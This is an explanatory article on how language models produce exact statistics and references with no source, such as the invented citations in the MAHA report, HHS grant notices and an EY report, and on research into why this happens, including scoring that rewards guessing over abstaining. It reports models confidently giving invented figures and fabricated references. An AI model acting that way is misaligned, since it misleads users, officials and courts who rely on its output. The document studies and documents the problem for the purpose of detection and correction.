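# Invented Statistics: How Figures Made Up by Language Models Enter the Public Record

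## What an unsourced statistic is and how it becomes a citable fact

An unsourced statistic is a published figure, correct or not, that nobody can trace to whoever measured or calculated it. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now produce them too. When asked for a number, a model will often give an exact one that isn't based on any measurement, document or calculation. Invented figures are one kind of hallucination, the usual term for plausible but false model output. Some of them enter the public record, meaning the official reports, court files, journalism, scholarly papers and reference works that people treat as citable.

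In May 2025 the US government published its "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report on childhood disease, which stated that 25–40% of mild asthma cases were overprescribed and cited a journal article. The article does not exist. *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don't Exist*, an investigation by the Washington news outlet NOTUS, reported that a search for the article's exact title led only to the MAHA report itself, and that the doctor named as first author denied writing it. The government then dropped the figure, according to *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.'s MAHA report* (Tuquero, 2025). AI researchers thought a language model was probably the cause, though officials did not say whether anyone had used one.

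### How a model arrives at a number

Developers train a language model to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across an enormous body of writing. The training program adjusts the model's internal settings to make the right fragment more likely next time. To answer a question, the finished model computes how likely each possible next fragment is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It produces numbers the same way. After the words "the share of patients who stop treatment within a year is", a percentage is very likely to follow, and some percentages are likelier than others. The model can therefore give a percentage even if nobody has measured that share.

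When a language model answers without consulting a document, it relies on recall, meaning what it retained from training. Models recall statistics poorly. In the benchmark *NaijaFacts* (2026), which tests models on facts about Nigeria, models correctly answered 59.8% of a handful of questions about the statistical system, such as what the abbreviation TFR (total fertility rate) stands for, but only 8.6% of questions that asked for an actual statistic. Many wrong answers from recall are real figures attached to the wrong place or year. *Right Number, Wrong State?* (2026) tested two models on the income limits that US states set for public health insurance. One model said New Mexico's limit for infants was 405%, which is New York's limit. That model gave another state's value in 19.9% of its responses, and the other model did so in 12.7%. On the limits for parents, the most common error was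 a figure from an earlier year.

In retrieval, the model fetches web pages or documents while it answers. The figure it gives then usually exists somewhere. Typical errors are taking a number from the wrong row of a table or reporting a percentage of households as a percentage of people. The model can also correctly copy a figure that was wrong on the page. If the search finds nothing useful, the model may fall back on recall with no indication in its answer.

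To calculate, the model passes numbers to a calculator or writes and runs a short program. This makes the arithmetic dependable, so mistakes come from the inputs or the choice of formula. For example, a program will divide an invented numerator by a real denominator and return the result to four decimal places.

A reader who sees "37%" in a sentence cannot tell how the figure was produced. The sentence omits the figure's provenance, the chain that leads from the published number back to the measurement or calculation behind it.

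### Four kinds of bad figure

The useful question about a published figure is how it relates to its supposed source. Suppose a city council has commissioned a briefing on bicycle theft. The examples below are all made up.

| Case | In the briefing | What a thorough check would find |
|---|---|---|
| Invented figure with no source | "Railway stations account for 34% of bicycle thefts." | Nobody has counted thefts by location. |
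| Invented figure with an invented reference | The same sentence, with a footnote to a 2019 journal article. | Nobody has counted, and the article does not exist. |
| Misattributed figure | "According to the police's annual report, railway stations account for 34% of bicycle thefts." | The annual report is real but contains no such number. |
| Real figure distorted in copying | "Bicycle theft rose by 34% last year." | The police did record a rise of 34%, over five years. |

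The MAHA report distorted a statistic from a paper it cited. The report said antipsychotic prescriptions for children increased by 800% between 1993 and 2009, but NOTUS found that the paper gave an eight-fold increase between 1995 and 2005. An eight-fold increase is 700%, so the report changed both the dates and the size of the increase.

A number can be accurate even if the reference beside it is invented. The same report stated that about 20–25% of adolescents had symptoms of anxiety and 15–20% had symptoms of depression, citing another article that does not exist. According to Tuquero, the government's corrected version instead cited a report by KFF, a health policy organisation, with figures of 21% and 17%. The original numbers were therefore about right, but readers of the first version had no way to know that.

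### Mutant statistics and citogenesis

People garbled and invented statistics long before language models existed. In *Telling the Truth About Damned Lies and Statistics*, the sociologist Joel Best (2001) calls the garbled kind "mutant statistics". He gives an example from a doctoral student's research proposal: "Every year since 1950, the number of American children gunned down has doubled." Best calculated that if one child was killed in 1950, there would have been 32,768 deaths in 1965, a year in which the FBI identified 9,960 criminal homicides in the whole country, adults included. By 1995, the yearly toll would have been about 35 trillion.

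The student had copied the sentence correctly from a 1995 journal article. Best wrote to the article's author, who named the Children's Defense Fund, an advocacy group, as the source. But the group had written in its yearbook only that the annual number of such deaths had doubled once since 1950. The author had reworded this into an absurd claim, the journal's editor had let it through, and the student had repeated it. Any of them could have caught the error by arithmetic alone. Best distinguishes such mutant statistics from those that were "born bad", which rested on guesses or dubious data from the start. Invented figures belong in the second group.

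Wikipedia made it possible for a baseless figure to acquire a source after the fact. In March 2009, its article on the Casio F-91W digital watch began incorrectly giving the release year as 1991. The watch came out in 1989. A 2011 BBC article repeated the error, and its writer had probably taken the date from Wikipedia. Wikipedia's editors normally treat the BBC as reliable, so the mistake became hard to remove, even though people who checked with primary sources kept getting 1989. It stood until 2019, when the Las Vegas television station KSNV published an article about the error that editors could cite for the correction. The cartoonist Randall Munroe had named this loop "citogenesis" in a 2011 strip of his web comic *xkcd*. A broader term, "citation laundering", describes how a baseless figure appears more reliable each time a more respected source repeats it, with or without a loop.

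### What language models change

A language model can make up a statistic without a real claim to garble or a person to garble it, both of which Best's mutant statistic required. It can fill a page with figures in seconds at almost no cost, and the number of people who might check them has not grown to match. The surrounding prose is also fluent, so an editor loses some of the old warning signs, such as a clumsy sentence or a missing unit.

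The larger change is probably that language models supply a ready-made reference. The invented citations in the MAHA report had correct formatting, reputable journals and realistic DOIs (digital object identifiers, the permanent codes that publishers assign to articles). Before language models, a nonexistent article seldom got into a footnote unless somebody deliberately made it up. Now a writer can cite one in good faith. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told Tuquero that models asked for academic references will often make something up if they find no exact match, "especially if prompted to support a specific point". Many people work this way, writing the sentence first and looking for support afterwards. A model that searches the web is more likely to return an article that exists, but the article may not contain the number.

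### From model output to the public record

An unsourced statistic first appears in a language model's answer to one user. It is easiest to check and remove at this stage, because only that user has seen it and can simply delete it. The developer could have trained the model to abstain, either by saying that it does not know or by leaving a field empty. Failing that, the user can ask where the number comes from and open the source.

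Then the user pastes the figure into a draft, where nothing marks it as a chatbot's answer any longer, and colleagues may reasonably assume that the drafter looked it up. Co-authors, the client or the head of the office could check it at this stage, but each may assume that someone else already has.

At publication, the duty to check passes to editors, peer reviewers and the officials who sign off on a document. The MAHA report cited more than 500 studies and other sources, and seven that did not exist got past everyone who cleared it. Reporters found them a week after release. A publisher can still correct a document after release, but the correction helps only those who hear of it. The White House edited or replaced at least 18 citations, and NOTUS found that it had stopped marking its changes in the text as reporters found more errors. Anyone who had copied the asthma figure in the first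 week would have found no notice in the document that it had been removed.

Once other people cite the figure, a quick check is no longer enough. Suppose a charity repeats the asthma percentage and cites the MAHA report. That report exists, and its first version did contain the number, so a fact-checker who looks up only the charity's source will miss the invented article that the report cited. Each citing author could trace the figure to its origin, as Best did by going to the library and then writing to the journal article's author, but that is a lot of work for one sentence.

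AI systems come last, when they take in the published document during training or retrieve it later. The companies that assemble training data could remove withdrawn versions, and a model with web access could look for a correction. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) gives some idea of what happens when neither happens. Researchers wrote 59 questions whose answers differ between an official text as first published and its corrected version, and put them to five models without supplying any documents. Of the 295 answers, 167 gave neither version. Another 127 committed to one version, and 57 of those (45%) gave the uncorrected one.

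Only one answer in the set was a plain "don't know". All five models, for instance, answered that a certain safety test for plastics in contact with food is not mandatory. That matches the EU regulation as first published, but the corrected regulation makes the test mandatory. Officials made these ordinary drafting errors, which had nothing to do with AI, so the experiment bears only on the last step. The result is fairly discouraging, because even a formal, public correction often failed to reach the models.

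### Why references are easier to check than numbers

A reference identifies a specific document and where to find it, so a checker can establish within minutes whether the document exists. For the article on adolescent anxiety cited in the MAHA report, a title search found no real article, the DOI led to an error page, and the cited pages of *JAMA Pediatrics* contained a different article by different people. Journals publish lists of their contents, so an article's absence from the list is close to proof that it does not exist. A computer program can run the same test on thousands of references.

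No such list exists for numbers. If a search for "34% of bicycle thefts" finds nothing, the figure may still come from an unpublished survey, or somebody may have calculated it from two numbers in a police spreadsheet. Showing that a figure has no basis means checking every possible source. In *A baseless statistic could harm the Indigenous Peoples*, Fernández-Llamazares, Fa and colleagues (2024) did this for the claim that 80% of the world's biodiversity lies in Indigenous territories. The thirteen researchers searched two scholarly databases and found the claim in 348 documents, 186 of them peer-reviewed articles. The earliest potential source was a 2001 encyclopedia chapter, but its statistic was that Indigenous peoples live in nearly 80% of the world's terrestrial ecoregions. An influential 2008 World Bank report cited a different publication, in which the closest match was about forest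 cover maintained by seven communities in the Philippines. Only two documents had questioned the 80% figure, and a fact-checking service had confirmed it.

A match with a published value does not prove where a model's wrong figure came from, because numbers can match by coincidence. *GT-FENG* (2026) compared real published values with 981 wrong answers that nine models gave consistently to questions about Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Against a sparse set of reference values, 58.6% of the wrong answers had an exclusive match. Against a denser set, the share fell to 33.1%, and for seven of the nine models more than half of the wrong answers matched several possible sources. A model that answers 259% for Louisiana may have learned Maryland's figure, or it may have generated a plausible number that happens to match Maryland's.

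Researchers can therefore count invented references across whole bodies of literature. For invented figures, they mostly have individual cases that someone traced by hand, and tests in which they ask a model questions that they already know the answers to or know have no answer.

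## Why language models produce exact figures they cannot source

A widely discussed account of why language models invent facts comes largely from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that early training makes some false answers statistically expected, even if every sentence in the training text is true. Later training should remove them, but developers compare models on tests that reward guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revised the argument for the journal *Nature* and added experiments. The examples in both papers are mostly birthdays and dissertation titles, but the reasoning also applies to statistics with some adjustments.

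### How true training text leads to false figures

Pretraining, the first stage, fits the model to an enormous collection of text and produces a base model, which assigns a probability to every possible piece of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that writing only true statements is, in a precise sense, harder for such a model than telling true statements from false ones.

They imagine a sorting test. Half of its statements come from the training text and are all valid, and the other half are plausible errors chosen at random. Any base model can serve as the sorter. A statement counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible errors, and as an "error" otherwise. The theorem links the two tasks:

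error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements, which is usually much smaller than E. The last term, δ, compares the total probability the model gives to all statements above the cut-off with their share of real text.

Both kinds of sorting mistake lead the model to write false statements. A false statement above the cut-off gets a high probability, so the model will write it fairly often. A true statement below the cut-off gets very little probability, and when δ is small, the probability that should have gone to such statements has to go to false ones instead.

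The unemployment rate of a small town in 2014 could plausibly be anywhere from 2.0% to 11.9%. To one decimal place, that makes 100 candidates, one right and 99 wrong. If the training text holds no clue, the model gives each candidate a probability of 1/100. This is just below the cut-off of 1/99, so the sorter labels all 100 as errors. It is right about the 99 wrong values but wrong about the true one, which makes up half the test, so its error rate is 50%. Here δ is zero, and the formula gives 2 × 50% − 1/99, or about 99%, which matches the error rate of a model that picks one of the 100 values at random.

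Spelling is different because it follows patterns. A model that has seen enough text can tell correct spellings from incorrect ones almost perfectly, so under the formula it can write with almost no spelling mistakes.

The argument holds only if δ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. If the model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements above the cut-off, rescaling their probabilities would improve its predictions, and training would push it in that direction. Kalai and colleagues call this a weak form of calibration. Calibration usually means that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, but here it means only that the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off is close to their share of the text.

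### Facts that appear only once

Alan Turing devised an estimator that can be used to estimate how much is missing from a training collection without listing the missing facts. A naturalist who catches 100 butterflies, 20 of them the only specimen of their species, can estimate that the next butterfly has about a 20% chance of belonging to a new species. Kalai and colleagues apply this estimator to facts that follow no pattern. They define the singleton rate as the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

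The full theorem subtracts δ and two corrections from the singleton rate. The first correction is 2/E, where E is now the smallest number of wrong answers for any question. The second is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With 99 wrong values per question, the corrections total about 2.2 percentage points for ten billion examples and almost 14 for a million, so the limit is loose for small collections. The theorem also shows that some calibrated model can get its error rate down to roughly the singleton rate.

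The expected errors are on facts that the model never saw. The number of singletons, the facts it saw exactly once, indicates how many unseen facts there are. The model may memorise every singleton and still make these errors.

Language models seem especially likely to invent official statistics, because most of these figures appear in few places. Thousands of articles repeat a country's unemployment rate, but a town's rate for one year may appear in only one table. A table covering 300 towns over 20 years holds 6,000 figures, and hardly anyone quotes most of them. Other towns' tables may not be in the training data at all. This roughly fits the results in *NaijaFacts*, where models could usually explain a statistical abbreviation but seldom recall an actual statistic.

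A town's unemployment rate is somewhat less arbitrary than a birthday, though. The theorem assumes that each correct answer is drawn at random, independently of the answers to other questions, but a model that has seen the national rate, the rates in neighbouring towns or the town's rate for the previous year can guess close to the true figure. Under the theory, 4.3% is still simply an error if the true rate is 4.5%. The theory is therefore better at predicting that an exact statistic will be wrong than at predicting how far off it will be.

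The singleton argument is weakest for invented references, the best-documented kind of invention. Scholars mention their publications on web pages, in CVs and in other articles, so few references should be singletons, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and suggest another cause, that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

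Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on models small enough to control. They trained simple word-pair models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the share of records seen only once in training went from 0% to 100%, the share of false records the models produced rose from about 0% to about 50%. This slope of one half is consistent with the theorem because miscalibration also rose, and the theorem subtracts it from the share of records seen only once.

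Miao and Kearns then trained four small language models on made-up biographies, and again the models invented less when fewer facts appeared only once in the training data. In one of these models, repeating 5% of the examples ten times in the last stage of training cut invented statements by about 40%. The repetition made the model overconfident about some facts and so worsened its calibration, which under the theory permits fewer errors. In the two GPT-2 models, however, repetition helped only at the start of training, and only by 8–10%. The experiment supports the direction of the effect, but Miao and Kearns found that its size varied too much between models to give a usable formula. Two of the theory's inventors, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, reviewed the paper for the journal.

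### Decimals and digit bias

A town's rate of 4.3% looks measured because people normally write a decimal only when they have a measurement to support it. A base model writes one because decimals are common in that kind of sentence. It can learn the format from other towns' rates, much as it learns spelling, but the value follows no such pattern. The model can therefore get the percentage sign, decimal point and number of digits right without any information about the town.

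A more precise guess is also less likely to be correct. If the true figure is equally likely to be any of the 100 values from 2.0% to 11.9% in steps of 0.1, the guess "4.3%" has a 1% chance of being correct, while "about 4%" has a 10% chance because ten of those values round to 4. A model that retained the real figure from a source could also write "4.3%", so the reader can't tell from the number whether it was recalled or guessed. Kalai and colleagues observe that bluffs on exams are often similarly specific, such as "September 30" rather than "Sometime in autumn".

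The digits in made-up figures can skew low. In many real collections of numbers, low first digits are more common than high ones, a pattern called Benford's law. The probability that a number begins with the digit d is log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is about 30% for 1 and under 5% for 9. In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) asked whether language models learn this pattern and reproduce it where it doesn't apply. They call this preference for small digits "digit bias".

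They began with the training text. In Olmo-Mix-1124, a public 22.4-terabyte collection, the frequencies of digits closely followed Benford's law. Next they built a test in which every digit from 0 to 9 appears equally often in the correct answers, so that an unbiased model would write each digit 10% of the time. It has seven kinds of task, with over 1,000 examples of each:

- addition or subtraction
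- multiplication
- division
- evaluating a function
- finding a root to the nearest whole number
- solving a linear equation
- continuing a sequence

Six open models, from families including Llama, Qwen and Mistral, wrote too many small digits. In Mistral-7B's answers, the digit 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits, and 8 and 9 were scarce. When that model's answer was wrong, the first incorrect digit was even more likely to be small.

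To find where in the model the preference for small digits arises, Shao and colleagues checked which digit the model favoured after each layer. Small digits gained most of their advantage in the last few layers, mainly from components called feed-forward neurons. Summed over the model, how strongly the neurons promoted each digit closely matched the digit's frequency in the training text (a correlation of 0.949). The team then switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most promoted the digit 1, in four models and four of the tasks. In Mistral-7B's answers to the root problems, the share of 1s fell from 21.6% to 10.7%. Accuracy rose in 11 of the 16 combinations of model and task, fell in four and stayed the same in one, and it never changed by more than 1.5 percentage points.

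Digit bias is real in these models but explains few of their errors. The researchers say they have not shown that the training text causes the bias, since that would require training models on altered text. They tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable settings inside a model), which is small by current standards, and only on arithmetic tasks with a correct answer. Nobody has shown here that the same bias affects invented statistics. If it does, it would make them harder to spot, because many genuine statistics also favour small digits.

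### Why guessing survives later training

After pretraining, developers train the model further to be helpful and accurate. This stage, called post-training, could teach the model to abstain from questions like the one about the town, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages abstaining. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or a blank. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of guessing each of 1,000 obscure statistics correctly. Always guessing would earn it about 50 points and produce about 950 false figures, while always abstaining would earn it 0 points and put it last.

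A penalty for errors changes the calculation. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a blank 0, and an error cost t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen threshold between 0 and 1. A model whose answer is right with probability p can expect p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points from answering. That is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 an error costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 version misprints this as 2.)

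| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Expected score if 60% sure | Expected score if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests, nine of which gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer containing false statements. OpenAI's plain-language article on the research, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), shows how this scoring distorts comparisons between models. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the older model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on the other 52%. The older model ranks higher on accuracy alone, but if each correct answer earned 1 point and each error lost 3, it would score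 −201 per 100 questions against −56 for the newer one.

The *Nature* version tests whether ordinary scoring would discourage a developer from having a model answer each question twice and abstain if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Kalai and colleagues applied this remedy to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all since superseded. Errors fell in all four models, but so did accuracy, which dropped from 49% to 36% in Grok 4. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, including the penalty for wrong answers, and scored accordingly, the remedy improved the results at every penalty. Without the remedy, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by leaving every question blank.

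This shows that the incentive exists, but not that it is why today's models invent things. The researchers did not train otherwise identical models under different scoring rules. OpenAI acknowledges in its article that tests "do not directly cause hallucinations".

It is also unclear whether models can act on a threshold stated in a question. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models. At t = 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstentions, but the rate fell by 0.8 points. The models responded to the wording and largely ignored the number. Even when Moon gave them the probability that an answer was correct, so they only had to compare two numbers, they scored 0.037 on a scale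 where 1 means following the rule exactly.

Larger models do somewhat better. The four in the *Nature* experiment abstained more as the threshold rose, with one exception. But in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering as the penalty grew, and their scores dropped far below zero on hard questions. Adding a sentence that told them to use their confidence to avoid the penalty changed almost nothing. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) is more optimistic but found that the prompt's wording mattered. A prompt that worked for GPT-4o had no significant effect on Gemma 3 27B. Of 20 paraphrases tested, 13 got Gemma to abstain on over 80% of questions when the instructions demanded 100% confidence.

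### Signals inside the model

A model can abstain at the right moment only if its internal state differs between having an answer and lacking one. Researchers have found such differences. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that in 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic identified a mechanism that makes a model decline to answer by default. Features that respond to familiar names switch this mechanism off. If they do so by mistake, the model invents an answer. A question about the unemployment rate in a well-known town might cause this mistake, because the town's name is familiar even if the rate is not.

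Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models just before they wrote the first word of a response. Using three sets of questions, some of them unanswerable, they compared the most likely opening for an answer with the most likely opening for an abstention. The gap between the two was usually smaller for unanswerable questions, so the models had some information about whether a question could be answered. They still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% to 41% depending on the model. Typically, about 5% of a model's components had the most influence on the choice. Among these, the components that favoured answering acted in earlier layers, while those that favoured abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the result.

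Those questions were not specifically about numbers. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) tested three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on numerical questions about company filings. Each model answered every question once, then answered all the questions it had got wrong and a random sample of the rest eight more times. Wang weighted the results to represent the full set. On FinQA, the larger of two question sets, 15–23% of answers were wrong even when all eight repeats agreed with the first answer. Getting the same figure again is therefore weak evidence that it is right.

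Wang also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict errors from the model's internal activity. Given one right and one wrong answer from this unanimous group, the probe ranked them correctly 68–77% of the time, against 55–63% for the best signals from the model's output. In a pilot, a probe on an untrained model scored about 63%, so part of that success did not depend on what the models had learned. The probes also lost accuracy on the other set of questions. The models were given the filings, so these errors were misreadings and miscalculations, which may leave different traces from a statistic with no source.

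*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that all such signals mainly show whether a model is recalling something it learned, and only indirectly whether the answer is true. An answer with no basis in what the model learned may stand out, but one built from real, related knowledge may look the same internally as a correct one. Statistics are prone to the second kind of error. The model that gave New York's income limit for New Mexico was probably recalling a real number, so a detector based on these signals could easily have missed the error.

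Models can also go wrong when they have every fact they need, so missing knowledge cannot be the whole explanation. For *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. In the hardest version, models chose the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37% of cases, depending on the model and its settings. Models made many of these errors even though they answered correctly when asked about the deciding fact by itself. The researchers attribute this to strong associations from training, which can override a detail in the question.

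### Is invention inevitable?

The singleton limit is a lower limit on errors for a base model that answers from training alone and whose probabilities match its training text. Developers can deliberately break that match in post-training, for example by teaching the model to reply "I don't know the unemployment rate in this town in 2014", which few people write in ordinary text. The theorem's measure of the mismatch, δ, then becomes large, and the limit shrinks or disappears. The model may still be calibrated in the everyday sense that its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

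Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system could hold the labour office's whole table and return the town's rate exactly. Retrieval gives a language model some of the same advantage, because the model can use a figure that appears only once on the web if the search finds it. If the search fails, ordinary scoring again rewards guessing over saying "I don't know".

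Other researchers claim to have proved that no language model can avoid hallucination. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the best-known result, that for any model a computer can run, there is some computable set of correct answers that the model will get wrong somewhere. It concludes that developers should aim to reduce and manage hallucinations, since they cannot eliminate them. But the theorem shows only that errors exist, not how often they occur or whether they occur on questions people actually ask. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025), which offers its own impossibility proof, acknowledges work showing that enough good training data can make hallucinations statistically negligible.

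In some areas of mathematics, no program can answer every yes-or-no question correctly. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) explains that a program that may abstain can avoid all errors, in the extreme case by never answering, but is still limited in how many questions it can safely answer. For certain pairs of question sets, no program can answer all of both correctly. The limit comes from undecidable problems, which do not include looking up a town's unemployment rate. If the labour office published the figure, a program can find it, and if nobody measured it, the program can say so. A developer therefore cannot use these theorems to excuse a model that invents the figure.

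The strongest objection to the scoring explanation comes from Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), who in *Incentives or Ontology?* call hallucination "an architectural inevitability" of the transformer, the design behind most current language models. In their view, a transformer only continues patterns of words and cannot detect when a continuation has no basis in fact. Where the training text contains little on a subject, it produces something that fits the pattern. They argue that better scoring could teach it to write "I don't know" more often, but only as another pattern, without understanding when the phrase applies. They propose an external checker that compares each claim with a structured store of facts and blocks those it cannot confirm, and they report that this prevented all false answers in their tests.

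The objection is convincing in part, because a number doesn't show whether it was measured, and a model without access to the labour office's table cannot check its guess. An external check is the obvious remedy, and the database in Kalai and colleagues' example works on the same principle. But the claim that a transformer has no usable signal of its own ignorance is much harder to defend. Nguyen and colleagues found such a signal in all ten models they examined, and a small program that read it improved the choice between answering and abstaining by 12 percentage points. The success of an external checker also doesn't show that other methods fail.

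*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) takes a position in between, arguing that theoretical limits and flawed data guarantee some errors and that scoring then multiplies them. It says post-training adds another incentive, because human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A model trained on their preferences learns to sound confident, and an exact percentage sounds more confident than "I could not find a figure".

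Moon reviews training experiments that offer some evidence on whether changing the incentives would help. When researchers stated the threshold in the question during training, it had little or no effect on the trained models' answers. Models that were each trained for a single fixed penalty did better when the penalty was high. Training incentives can therefore change when a model answers, but getting one model to adjust to whatever stakes a user states has proved much harder.

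## Invented figures and references in government and consultancy reports

Journalists, lawyers and a software company have found what appear to be references and figures invented by language models in documents from several governments and from all of the "Big Four" accounting and consulting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). Most of the findings concern references, but in several cases a number or factual claim depended on a false reference.

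### Asthma drugs and advertising in the MAHA report

A commission led by the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published the MAHA report on 22 May 2025. The report said that in asthma "an estimated 25-40% of mild cases are overprescribed" oral corticosteroids, which reduce inflammation. It cited a nonexistent article that listed Harold Farber, a lung specialist, as first author. Farber told NOTUS that he had done similar research, but his study covered one Medicaid programme in Texas from 2011 to 2015, and he called it "a tremendous leap of faith" to generalise from that to the whole country in 2025. Nobody has shown whether the percentage is a distorted version of a real finding or a model made it up.

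The commission also blamed drug advertising for a rise in prescriptions of antidepressants and ADHD medication to children, and cited two articles as "broadly illustrative". NOTUS found neither in the named journals' tables of contents. Robert Findling, the supposed first author of one, is a real psychiatric researcher, but his university confirmed that he never wrote it. NOTUS could find no ADHD researcher matching the first author of the other. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, listed as first author of the article on adolescent anxiety, said she and her colleagues had studied the subject but had not written that paper. Farber, Findling and Keyes all work in the relevant field, so a reader who recognised their names would have had less reason to check the citations.

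Some of the real papers the commission cited did not support its claims either. It cited one review to show that therapy alone works at least as well as psychiatric medicine, but a statistician who worked on the review said it had not covered psychotherapy. It also cited a study of college students in a claim about children's sleep.

The evidence that someone used a language model is circumstantial. According to Tuquero, *The Washington Post* found the string "oaicite" in some of the report's web addresses, and ChatGPT users have reported the same string in that chatbot's output. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, blamed "formatting issues". When asked whether anyone had used AI, she referred the question to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which did not answer Tuquero's enquiry.

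Undark's *‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Nonexistent Studies* (2025) noted that HHS was editing the document within a day of the NOTUS story. The new asthma sentence had no percentage: "There is evidence of overprescription of oral corticosteroids for mild cases of asthma." The commission had originally linked antidepressant advertisements to "inappropriate parental requests for antidepressants". The corrected version said advertising "is believed to encourage greater use of psychotropic medications in adolescents", and cited a 2006 study of data from 1994 to 2001. That study exists, but it is weaker support than the first version appeared to have, because its data are old and it reports what its authors believed about advertising.

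A spot check of the MAHA report's footnotes could easily have missed the nonexistent sources. CIDRAP's *MAHA report on chronic disease in US kids includes fake citations* puts the number of footnotes at 522, and NOTUS counted seven sources that did not exist. If an official had picked 20 footnotes at random, the chance of hitting none of those seven would have been about 76%. The official would have had to check about 50 to have a fifty-fifty chance of finding one. Tuquero's count was different, with four nonexistent titles and three real papers whose findings were misreported.

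### Seven articles on "body literacy"

A year later HHS published another set of doubtful references, this time to support a condition on federal grants. In June 2026 it invited applications for money to prevent teenage pregnancy and required every recipient to teach "body literacy", an understanding of how a healthy body works. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) explains why the department needed evidence. By law, three quarters of the money must go to copies of programmes that rigorous evaluation has proved effective. HHS conceded in its notice that the country had almost no standards for teaching body literacy.

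The notices cited seven articles on the subject. Kate Talmor, a lawyer for the counties and organisations suing HHS, searched for all seven and could not find five of them as cited. Two appeared to be wholly invented, and the other three had titles similar to those of real articles in different journals. Crosscheck reports that the real articles did not help HHS's case. One measured sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners, but HHS had cited it on adolescents' sexual decisions. Another reviewed family planning methods, and HHS had used it to claim that girls who learn body literacy are more likely to remain abstinent.

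In August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2026) described such references as "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". In Cooper (2026), *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the judge then blocked the policy until a final ruling. The citations were only a small part of the reasoning. The judge also found that HHS had probably used terms too vague to follow, ignored contrary evidence and changed its policy without explaining why. HHS offered little defence on any of these points at that stage, so nobody has tested Talmor's findings in a full hearing.

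### EY's $200 billion

EY Canada's report on fraud in customer loyalty schemes, *Points of Attack*, is the clearest example of how doubtful numbers move between documents. In the summary, EY valued the world's loyalty points at more than $200 billion and put the unused share at 30–50%. On page 10, it gave $200 billion as the value of the unused points alone. If those are 30–50% of the total, all the points together must be worth between $400 billion and $667 billion. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and checking citations, reported the contradiction in its investigation series *Chasing the Hallucinations*.

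EY cited a *Forbes* article for the first meaning and a McKinsey report for the second. GPTZero concluded that neither exists. It found the same McKinsey reference in a post that *Financial IT*, a small British trade magazine, had published six months before EY's report. The post claimed that more than $200 billion in points "sit idle each year". EY had apparently repeated the magazine's baseless reference and so given it the authority of a Big Four firm, which is known as citation laundering.

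GPTZero also found a real *Forbes* article from 2020, two years before ChatGPT existed, that uses the phrase "$200 billion loyalty economy". Someone may once have calculated the figure properly. EY's $200 billion is an unsourced statistic with invented references, but it would be going too far to say that a model invented the number.

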